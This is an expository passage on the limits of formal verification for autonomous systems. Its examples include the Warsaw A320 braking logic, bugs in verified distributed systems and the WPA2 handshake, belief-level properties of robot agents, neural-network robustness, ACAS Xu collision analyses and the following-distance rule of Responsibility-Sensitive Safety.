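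The left shock absorber stayed extended because the aircraft was landing fast and leaning to the right. The crew had banked to counter a crosswind and had kept up extra speed because pilots ahead of them had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind. The aeronautical engineer Leyman (1996) estimated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, leaving only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Each shock absorber needed about 6.3 tonnes to compress it, so the aircraft would have been too light on its wheels to compress both even with its wings level.

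So the assumption that failed for reverse thrust was that an aircraft on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed. The textbook version fits the wheel brakes better, because they depended on wheel rotation and the commission thought the aircraft had probably aquaplaned from the start of its run. Leyman gives a different condition for reverse thrust, under which fast-turning wheels could also have released it. If he is right, aquaplaning helped to block reverse thrust. But he took his facts from the commission's report and doesn't explain why he differs from it here. The commission states its version twice, so that version is probably safer to use.

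The textbook version also simplifies the cause. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. They had landed with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, too fast and too far along the runway, when they could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission listed the design of the braking system and poor information in the operating manual as factors that had affected the crew's actions. Leyman's calculations suggest that any one of several changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. He estimated that it needed about 3,160 metres to stop. Removing the delay in braking would have reduced this to 2,745 metres, and keeping the airspeed within the airline's own limit would have reduced it to 2,700. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde is suitably cautious, writing only that the accident "might have resulted" from a wrong assumption about the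 wheels.

Finally, "moving on the runway" is ambiguous. For nine seconds the right wheels were down but the left gear had not registered a landing. The pilots believed they had landed, but the software's test for landing was not met. Designers have reason to make that test strict, because reverse thrust in the air can cause a crash. A looser test, which Leyman says the Airbus A330 and A340 used, required only one main gear and the nose gear to be down. It would have allowed braking sooner at Warsaw, but any loosening reduces protection against a false signal in flight. The commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override, which would have given pilots the final decision.

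None of these accounts mentions a formal proof of the braking logic. If somebody had proved that reverse thrust became available exactly when both shock absorbers were compressed, the proof would have been correct, and the aircraft would still have behaved as it did.

### The steps between a proof and a requirement

The full argument from the machine to the people it serves has five premises:

1. The machine satisfies S.
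2. The atomic propositions in S, K and R stand for what people take them to stand for.
3. K is true wherever and whenever the machine operates.
4. K and S together entail R.
5. R is what people need.

The machine meets the stated requirement if the first four premises are true, and the requirement is worth meeting if the fifth is true. A model checker's result supports only the first premise, and only if the model is faithful. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) treats checking the first and fourth premises as verification. He treats validation as checking whether developers have found and understood all the relevant requirements and facts about the environment.

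Premise 2 needs a separate entry because person_detected is only a label in the logic. Zave and Jackson ask developers to write a *designation* for each basic term. *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from their 1997 paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what the term means in the environment. Jackson warns that a convenient noun may not pick out anything definite. In an airline's software, for example, it may be unclear whether "flight" includes a cancelled flight. The corridor robot's developers would have to decide whether person_present covers someone behind a glass door, or a hand reaching out of a bed.

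The content of a specification can go wrong at any of the last four premises, and the fourth can fail in two ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Could a stronger proof tool detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An atomic proposition stands for the wrong thing (premise 2) | A warehouse robot sets pallet_loaded to true when its forks rise, even if they are empty. | No |
| An assumption is false (premise 3) | A robot mower tracks its position by counting wheel turns, but its wheels slip on wet grass. | No |
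| A threshold or deadline is wrong (premise 4) | A robot arm must stop within half a second of a hand crossing a light beam, but the hand can reach it in a quarter of a second. | Yes, if K gives the hand's distance and speed |
| A property is missing (premise 4) | A crop-spraying robot must stop driving when a person comes near, but nothing requires it to stop spraying. | Yes, if R covers the spray |
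| Nobody wanted the requirement (premise 5) | A care-home robot wakes every resident once an hour to check that they are well. | No |

Both "yes" answers depend on somebody having written K and R in a form that a tool can read. A level crossing example from Godfrey and colleagues shows what such a check can do. R is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. S is that the gate starts to come down when a train is 200 metres away. S alone does not entail R, but it does if K includes the facts that the gate takes 10 seconds to close and that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second. If K instead allowed trains to travel at 30 metres per second, a tool could report that a train may reach the crossing in under seven seconds, while the gate is still moving, and the developers would know that 200 metres was too short.

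However, the tool would accept any K that made the proof succeed. Godfrey and colleagues tell students that when the entailment fails, they can strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge or weaken the requirement. An engineer can therefore obtain a proof by adding to K that all trains are slow, whether or not they are. The tool also doesn't check whether R is the right requirement. Godfrey and colleagues ask what happens to a car already on the crossing when the gate comes down. If the gate traps the car, R can still be true when a train hits the car, because R mentions only the train and the gate.

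False assumptions are hard to find partly because they can concern things that seem to have nothing to do with the machine. Van Lamsweerde describes a car whose automatic handbrake should release when the driver wants to pull away. The controller can't sense what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. But when the air conditioning starts on a hot day, the engine speeds up to power it, and the handbrake releases.

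An assumption can also be true in one building and false in another. Easterbrook gives the example of a door meant to keep out unauthorised people, which opens for anyone with a valid password. It may work in an office but fail in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, even though the software and its specification are the same. Similarly, a hospital might move its robot from a corridor with a dry floor to one near the kitchens, where the floor may be wet. Nothing in an earlier proof would show that its assumption of a dry floor might now be false. A proof tool can list the assumptions a proof used so that people can check them, and a robot can monitor some of them while it runs.

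### Bugs in verified software

The lift, the handbrake and the level crossing are teaching examples. Two studies from 2017 examined software with published proofs. The software was not part of an autonomous system and dealt with computers exchanging digital messages, which are much easier to describe formally than a patient or a wet floor.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, so that the copies stay consistent even when a computer crashes. The developers of all three had used proof tools to verify their servers' code, which left a smaller gap between the model and the machine than checking a separate,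 simplified model does.

The researchers read the code and specifications, and wrote down what each system took for granted. They then tested the running systems with a program that disrupted the network and the disk, for example by duplicating messages or interrupting a write. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they reported what they found to the developers. They found 16 bugs:

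| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| The layer of code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 |
| The tools used for verification | 3 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The protocols that the developers had verified | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence for verification. Distributed protocols are notoriously difficult to implement, and the search lasted more than eight months and specifically included protocol bugs. They did find many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature, unverified systems.

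The 11 bugs in the connecting layer all arose because that layer did not behave as the verified code required. Chapar's algorithms, for example, depended on a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can deliver a message twice. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. One of Verdi's servers treated the result of a single read from the network as a client's whole request, and crashed when it received only part of one. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. In terms of the five premises, the developers had proved S but relied on a false K.

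The two specification bugs are closer to the choice of property. IronFleet's server contained code to carry out each client's request exactly once, even if the network delivered the request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines. The altered server still passed verification, because the specification did not require the feature. This could be serious for an application that relied on it, such as one that moved money between accounts. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, that their definition of correctness did not include the guarantee, and that the application could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug, on the grounds that applications generally expect the guarantee.

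In the other case, an example program for Chapar was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a new photo could also see the photo. The check tested for the post instead of the photo. The line just before it had already established that the post was there, so the check could never fail. The wrong atomic proposition had therefore also made the check vacuous.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from three systems and 16 bugs. They concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. Their search was also unlikely to find a requirement that nobody wanted, because it did not involve asking users what they needed.

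### A proved handshake

The other case affected ordinary Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, the two sides exchange four messages, called a handshake, to confirm each other's identity and agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key resets its counters, and the encryption is safe only if no counter value is used twice with the same key. The handshake was part of the WPA2 security standard and had gone 14 years without such an attack.

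The handshake also had a proof of security. In slides for an October 2017 talk, Vanhoef dated the proof to 2005 and explained that it showed the agreed key to be secret. His slides for another talk noted that researchers had also proved the encryption protocol secure. The attack does not refute the handshake's proof, because the attacker doesn't need to learn the key.

Users of Wi-Fi want their traffic to stay private. A secret key and a sound encryption method guarantee this only if devices never reinstall an old key and reset its counters. The argument for privacy therefore had to include a further property to verify, that a device installs each key only once, or else assume it. The assumption was false because devices could be made to reinstall a key.

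### Modelling errors and property errors

A verification engineer might object that most of these are failures of modelling, and that the developers had chosen good properties. Chapar's developers were right to want consistent data but wrong to treat the network as reliable. Secrecy is an obvious property to want for a key. On this view, the remedy is a more realistic model rather than a different property.

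Later work on Wi-Fi supports the objection. In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented a model that it describes as the first detailed enough to detect the key-reinstallation attacks. The model covers the handshake, the encryption protocol, several other mechanisms, and how they interact. Researchers needed this larger model before a proof tool could find the problem.

Whether a false assumption is an error in the model or in the property, though, depends partly on where the developer puts it. Suppose she assumes A, that the network never delivers a message twice. She can build A into the model by leaving out every run in which a message arrives twice, and then check φ. Or she can keep those runs and check A → φ, "if no message arrives twice, then φ". In linear temporal logic the two checks always give the same answer, because A → φ is true of every run that breaks A. Writing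 A into the property at least makes the assumption visible to anyone who reads the property.

A missing property is a different problem, because a more detailed model does not fix it. The IronFleet proof covered the server's actual code, including the seven lines that Fonseca and colleagues changed, but no property required the server to carry out each request once. The dispute with the developers was about R, specifically whether users of such a server need that guarantee, and modelling the server or the network in more detail would not settle it.

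The choice of property also affects what goes into the model, as it did with the corridor robot's brakes. Researchers trying to prove that a Wi-Fi key remains secret have little reason to model what a device does with the key. To prove that nobody can read the traffic, they would have to model how the device installs the key and when its counters reset.

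## Properties of beliefs and components, and properties of the whole system

People, floors and brakes are hard to model, so some researchers choose properties that do not refer to them. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) proposed verifying a system's choices instead of their effects.

Fisher and colleagues' approach suits systems built in layers. The lowest layer is sensors and motors. Above it, control software handles continuous tasks such as steering along a path. At the top, a program called an agent makes high-level decisions, such as whether to stop. They use a *rational agent*, which has explicit reasons for what it does. Its program contains beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), goals, and plans that determine how it acts on them. An intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing.

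Properties of such an agent need a few operators that LTL lacks. B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", and A means "the agent performs the action". For the corridor robot, a belief property might be:

G(B obstacle → F A stop)

One property to verify is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will issue a command to stop. Dennis's later overview of the same title, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describes an agent with two plans, which are to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow the path if it believes there is a path. Each belief can be present or absent, which gives four cases to check. If the agent believes both and the path-following plan has priority, the robot drives at the obstacle, and the model checker reports the error. Dennis writes that mistakes of this kind, where several things happen at once and the programmer has not ranked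 them correctly, are typical of what the method finds.

The checker runs the agent's actual program. Whenever the program reads its sensors, the checker tries every possible combination of reports. The result therefore holds for any sensor reports in any order, and nobody has to model the corridor.

### The case for verifying choices

Any proof about outcomes depends on a model of the world, and Fisher and colleagues argue that such a model can never be perfect. A proof about an agent's choices avoids this problem. It also matches how people judge one another. We regard a driver as behaving safely if she takes account of everything she knows and competently makes the safest choice she can see. Aircraft certification goes further and usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. A model checker can examine every choice an agent might make, which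 nobody can do for a pilot.

The strongest property of this kind is that the agent never knowingly chooses harm. For any goal g:

G(B(g → F bad) → ¬I g)

Suppose a robot never intends to achieve a goal that it believes would eventually lead to something bad. If the robot injures someone, investigators can rule out that it foresaw the injury and went ahead, and can look instead for a false or missing belief. Fisher and colleagues think this difference between accidental and deliberate danger matters to the public as well as to engineers.

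The method has also found real errors. One of the researchers' agents controls a satellite that must return to its path if a leaking fuel line pushes it off course. While trying to prove that the satellite would always return, the researchers discovered that a request to move elsewhere during the recovery could make it try to go to two places at once.

### When the agent is mistaken

Another of their examples is a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. They proved this property:

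G(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The property is that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a survivor buried under rubble, the robot can leave and the property still holds. Fisher and colleagues accept this, on the grounds that the robot made the best decision it could with the information it had. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but verifying the property does not show that the robot will find every survivor.

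Sometimes both blanks in a pattern contain beliefs. In the work on the British Rules of the Air, the rule about aircraft approaching head-on became the property that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its own direction is to the right. An unmanned aircraft with a jammed rudder would satisfy this property as long as its agent believed it was turning right.

An agent can also satisfy a belief property by knowing less. If the hospital removed the robot's person detector, the robot would never believe that anyone was in front of it, and so would never knowingly drive into anyone. A human driver who shut her eyes would be negligent, but the formula doesn't require the robot to look. That requirement has to come from a separate property about how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Fisher and colleagues identify this as the other half of the problem and leave it to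 other methods.

Their satellite example shows how to divide the work of verification. They could not prove that the satellite always stays on its path, because something might knock it off. They replaced this property with two others. The first is that if the satellite leaves its path, it eventually recognises that it has, and the second is that once it recognises this, it intends to return. The model checker can prove the second from the agent's program, but the first requires a separate study of the sensors.

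### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Trying every combination of sensor reports takes a lot of computation, which developers can reduce by assuming that some combinations never occur. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to make such assumptions less risky.

The example is a cruise control agent with four possible inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Any subset of these can be true, which gives 16 combinations at every step. The researchers wanted to prove that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always, sooner or later, believe either that it is safe to accelerate or that the driver is braking. With no assumptions, the proof took about 32 minutes and used 4,906 states. The researchers then assumed that the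 driver never presses both pedals at once and never accelerates when it is unsafe. These assumptions rule out six of the 16 combinations, and the proof then took about 8 minutes and used 1,677 states.

Their tool also generates a monitor from the same description of the assumptions. The monitor is a program that watches the running system and reports any event that the assumptions forbid. To test it, they changed the cruise control so that it no longer overrode the driver. The changed program passed the check with the assumptions but failed without them, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can prevent the car from ever braking. They then ran the program in a motorway simulator, where a driver could cause a crash by accelerating at the wrong moment, and the monitor raised an error as soon as the driver did so.

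This is better than leaving the assumption unchecked, but the warning comes only after the assumption has failed. Deciding what the car should do next is a separate design problem. It could hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode, but either may take longer than the situation allows.

A more basic limitation is that the monitor observes the agent's beliefs and actions but not the road. It can detect that the agent believes the driver is accelerating but does not believe that acceleration is safe. If the sensors wrongly report that the road is clear, the agent's beliefs are consistent with one another and the monitor reports no violation. For the same reason, a monitor of this type could not check the corridor robot's most important assumption, that whenever a person is present, a person is detected. When the detector misses someone, the monitor receives no event that it could flag.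 A second sensor that works differently might reveal some of these misses, but not any that the two sensors share. Ferrando and colleagues leave noise and uncertainty in the agent's beliefs to future work.

Monitors also raise false alarms. A driver who touches both pedals breaks an assumption without necessarily putting anyone in danger. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends looking for the weakest assumptions that guarantee the property, but concedes that designers may have to settle for stronger ones that a system can monitor efficiently. Stronger assumptions will fail more often while the car is still safe.

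### Why "detects every pedestrian" resists definition

The accuracy of beliefs about people depends mostly on perception, which now depends mostly on neural networks. A developer might want to prove that a car's network outputs "pedestrian" for every image that shows a pedestrian.

A verification tool needs the condition "x shows a pedestrian" written as a statement about pixel values. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which describes one such tool, covers only properties that consist of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, such as "input 3 lies between 0.2 and 0.4" or "output 1 is greater than output 2". A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million inputs, and, as with the corridor robot's detector, nobody can write constraints on those inputs that pick out the images showing pedestrians.

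The English phrase is also imprecise. It may or may not cover a reflection in a shop window, a life-size figure on a poster, or a woman so far away that she occupies two pixels. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, the slides for a 2021 talk, Seshia raised this difficulty by asking, "How do you specify 'a car'?"

Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, concludes that learned components cannot be verified. He argues that engineers should derive the properties they verify from requirements, but nobody builds an image classifier from requirements that state how dogs and cats look different. The network learns the difference from examples, as a child does, so there is nothing to verify it against. He would rather have intelligent controllers monitor the system as it runs and steer it away from problems.

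Seshia and colleagues agree that specifying such a component is hard, "perhaps even impossible", and propose specifying something else. An emergency braking system consists of a camera, a network, a controller and a car, and the developers can state what they want from all of it together:

G(dist(car, object) > Δ)

One property of the whole system is that the car always stays more than a distance Δ from any object. The formula for this property has no terms for pixels, labels or any other input or output of the network.

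The developers can then work backwards to what the network must achieve. *Safe AI* (2022) describes this step using a weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the controller's input that still guarantees a safe result. In every safe state, the perception component must produce an output that meets this condition. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and must stay more than 2 metres from a stationary obstacle. It needs 10 metres to stop. If the camera and software take half a second to react, it travels another 5 metres before braking. The network must therefore respond to any obstacle in the lane while the obstacle is still more than 17 metres away. It may miss an obstacle at 60 metres, and it may misclassify a dog as a cat at any distance, provided the car brakes for both.

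This answers part of Sifakis's argument. A braking system does not need a definition of dogs, so its network can have requirements without one. The derived requirement is still about obstacles, though, and proving that the network meets it would require a description of every image that an obstacle 17 metres away can produce. In practice, researchers use simulators to generate some of those images, which can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for this kind of analysis, tests perception inside a simulated system for the stated reason that the component has no specification of its own.

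Checking properties of the whole system is a good way to find the failures that matter. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) analysed an emergency braking system by combining a search for violations of the system's property with a separate analysis of its network. Analysing the whole system with a simpler function in place of the network guides the search for images that the network gets wrong. Seshia's slides show two of the resulting misclassifications. One was of no concern to the braking system and the other was a real hazard, but a count of the network's errors would have given them equal weight.

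The derived requirement is also incomplete, because a network that reported an obstacle in every frame would satisfy it. And minimum distance is unusually easy to write down. Sifakis lists 28 abilities that a Californian research programme proposed for self-driving cars, including making "appropriate right-of-way decisions", and doubts that anyone can break them down into formal properties.

### Local robustness

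Since researchers cannot define correct classification, they often verify a property that they can define. A network is locally robust at an input x if no small change to x alters its answer. More exactly, it is δ-locally-robust at x if it gives the same label to every x′ such that

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single input. For an image, the condition means no pixel changes by more than δ. The property is worth having because tiny alterations, some invisible to the eye, have made networks mislabel images they had labelled correctly.

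Local robustness does not require the network's label to be correct. Suppose the hospital robot's camera photographs a patient lying on the floor, and the network labels the picture "laundry". If it gives every nearby picture the same wrong label, it is locally robust at that point, and a tool can prove it. A network that labelled every image "empty corridor" would be locally robust at every point, whatever the images showed.

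Requiring robustness at every possible input would force a network to give every image the same label, because a series of small steps can blend any image into any other and no step may change the label. Developers therefore have to choose the inputs at which to require robustness. To choose well, they need to know which images lie safely inside a category, which is the knowledge they could not formalise in the first place.

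Robustness has no direct bearing on collisions either. In his slides, Seshia shows an altered photograph of a street sign that a network classifies as a bird house, and asks whether such an alteration could occur in practice and how it would affect the system containing the network. A car that brakes for anything solid in its lane would be just as safe with either label. Seshia also asks about large changes in pixel values that leave the scene effectively the same. If the camera tilts by one degree, almost every pixel may change by more than δ, so a proof of local robustness does not cover the tilted view.

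### ACAS Xu

Sifakis's argument applies less well to networks whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice in advance for many situations and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes. The table's size raised concern about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes.

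Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. The network scores five options (strong left, weak left, clear of conflict, weak right, strong right), and the system picks the one with the lowest score. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second, and a weak turn is 1.5.

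Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of these networks with a tool called Reluplex. Each network consists of linear equations and 300 units that output their input or zero, whichever is greater. Considering both possibilities for every unit would mean checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and if there is none, the property holds. It first solves the linear part without requiring the units to follow their rule, then repairs units that break the rule, and splits the problem into cases only when repeated repairs fail.

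They checked ten properties, including these two:

- If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score of the five.

The property about an intruder directly ahead held on all 42 networks tested, and the checks took just under eight hours in total. The property about a distant intruder failed on 35 of 36. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so when the intruder is distant. The researchers later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, which meant the property was too strict. Even with five well-understood inputs, people could write a plausible property and later find they didn't want it.

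All ten properties concern the advice a network produces from one set of input numbers. Whether a collision occurs depends on what happens over a minute or more, as the aircraft turns, the numbers change and the system advises again every second. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested combining their method with another to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the whole loop of networks and aircraft. The analysis assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed. An encounter was unsafe if the two aircraft started more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the system's range, and then came within 500 feet of each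 other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all the possible collisions into small groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and run the networks on each grid point to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. Discard the points where they would not.
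4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, in which case that group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are out of range of each other, which means that the system can fly from a legitimate start into a collision.

Because of the rounding, a failure found this way might not occur in the original system. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each failure without rounding, and used a finer grid if the collision disappeared. They had set out to prove the system safe, but usually found a real collision within a minute.

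In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran thought a longer range might fix this. They were more concerned about a case in which a faster intruder came from behind. The aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. The property about an intruder directly ahead does not apply to this encounter, so a network could satisfy it and still give the fatal advice.

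A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A local robustness test with a small δ would not compare the two inputs, although they describe almost identical physical situations.

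Such encounters were rare. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near-collision. Designers had often judged such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran also proved that, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system is safe under their assumptions if it rounds its inputs. The proof does not cover the original system, which does not round them.

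Both studies are old and concern an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so they do not establish how safe later versions are. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the 2017 success in verifying these networks as an indication that the technique could work on real-world ones. That is a fair claim about what the tool can process, but the networks that passed those checks belonged to a system that could steer an aircraft into a collision.

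### Connecting a component to the system

A component property supports a system property when someone has written down an argument from the first to the second, including every assumption it needs, and has evidence that the assumptions are true. This is the Zave–Jackson relation applied inside the machine, with each component's neighbours treated as part of its environment.

Dennis describes such an argument for a rescue rover. The system property is that if the rover needs to recharge, it will move to its charger. It depends on properties of three components:

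- If the agent that carries out plans believes the battery is low and is not already heading for the charger, it sends a recharge message. Once it believes the charger is the goal and has a route there, it orders the control system to follow it.
- If the agent that chooses goals believes a recharge is needed, it makes the charger the target.
- Every route that the planner suggests includes the current target.

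Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The researchers verified the components with different tools and used logic to combine the contracts. This layout makes gaps in the argument easier to see. The first property concerns a belief about the battery, so the conclusion also depends on a working battery monitor, which Dennis says the analysis should ideally include. She also reports that the contract for the goal-choosing agent covers any set of positions, but the proof covered only particular ones.

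In another of Dennis's examples, cars travel in a close convoy behind a lead vehicle. One tool proved that a car does not start to join unless it believes the leader has confirmed that it may. Another proved that if a car receives the leader's agreement, the car ahead of the joining position has made room. Together these suggest that no car joins before there is room, but only if a car never believes it has received an agreement that the leader did not send. This assumption may well be true, since a message from the leader normally creates the belief, but a forged message would make it false.

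An argument that ACAS Xu "does not collide" because it "turns when the intruder is directly ahead" would also need accurate sensors, an aircraft that turns as instructed, advice that stays consistent from one second to the next, and further properties for intruders that approach from every other direction. Bak and Tran assumed accurate sensors and an aircraft that turns as instructed, and still found collisions. The missing steps were therefore in the advice, which researchers had spent five years verifying.

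## Defining safety for a self-driving car

Bak and Tran could ask whether two aircraft ever collide because they assumed that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Nobody can assume that of other drivers on a motorway. No self-driving car in traffic can satisfy the obvious property, G ¬collision ("the car is never in a collision"). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car in a middle lane, surrounded by other vehicles, that cannot prevent a crash if they close in. Engineers can't keep the car out of such positions without leaving it in the parking lot, because they occur on every highway with more than two lanes.

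One response is to give up on proof and count accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they guess that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. These figures depend heavily on the thousandfold target. By the same reasoning, showing that a car only matches human drivers would take about 30 million miles.

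### From "never in a collision" to "never the cause"

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), keeps the proof and changes the property. The car may be in a collision, but it must never cause one. They took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and they broke it down into five rules:

1. Keep far enough back not to hit the car ahead.
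2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another.

A model checker cannot use "cause" or "recklessly" until somebody defines them. The paper's first definition makes a car responsible if it hits another from behind. But if two cars are climbing a hill and the front one rolls backwards into the other, most people would blame the front driver. RSS therefore defines a safe distance for each kind of encounter. When the distance between two cars becomes unsafe, each must make a "proper response", usually braking, and a car that fails to do so is responsible for any crash that follows. Where two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS reflects a judgement about fairness by setting a higher required braking rate for the car going the wrong way.

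Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their definition to agree with human judgement, to let the car drive assertively enough not to block traffic, and to be easy to verify. They considered requiring a front car to speed up a little when someone approaches too fast from behind, as a good driver might well do, but left this duty out to keep verification easy. It could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead, and a proof would then have to consider all the surrounding vehicles together. Without it, the car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration.

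The line between assertive and aggressive driving also varies from place to place. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls both terms social notions because they refer to what a particular society accepts. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translates some of the rules into a logic of obligation, partly to expose ambiguities that would go unnoticed in English.

### The following distance

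The rule against hitting someone from behind has the simplest mathematics. Two cars travel in the same direction in one lane, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, and the rear car happens to be accelerating at the time. The required gap follows in four steps:

1. For a reaction time ρ, the rear car accelerates at a. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ.
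2. It then brakes at b_r. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r).
3. Meanwhile the front car brakes at b_f and stops after v_f² / (2·b_f).
4. The gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's.

This gives

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

or zero, if the result is negative.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. Hasuo (2022) sets out the cases in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. If the front car brakes harder than the rear car, it becomes the slower car once their speeds match, and the gap then shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

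This argument fails if the rear car brakes harder than the vehicle in front. Suppose a developer tries to refine the model by entering a heavy lorry's true braking rate, 4 m/s², while the car behind it brakes at 8 m/s². The lorry is travelling at 20 m/s and the car at 30 m/s. Ignoring reaction time, the formula gives a gap of 6.25 metres, but the car would gain 12.5 metres on the lorry before their speeds matched, so it hits the lorry while both are moving.

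Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The rear car covers 15.375 metres before it brakes, by which time its speed is 31.5 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 56.25 metres. The required gap is 15.375 + 124.0 − 56.25, or about 83 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 82.7 metres and the required gap to about 42 metres.

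| Rear-car braking (m/s²) | Front-car braking (m/s²) | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 83.2 m |
| 6 | 8 | 41.8 m |
| 3 | 4 | 68.3 m |
| 4 | no limit | 139.4 m |

Changing one number halves the distance the property requires, but the property's structure stays the same and the same proof covers both versions. If cars are five metres long and keep exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour at the first setting and 2,300 at the second. With the shorter gap, the car must be able to brake at 6 m/s² whenever the rule requires it, which is less comfortable for passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react.

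In the third row, both braking rates are half those in the second, as they might be on a wet road. A car that kept using its dry-road values would leave a gap 26 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the extreme case in the last row to show why the model needs some limit on the front car's braking. Without one, the rear car must treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible.

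To satisfy the full property, the car must respond properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe. During the reaction time it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A proof by induction from one safe moment to the next shows that the car never hits a vehicle in front, provided that vehicle never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses.

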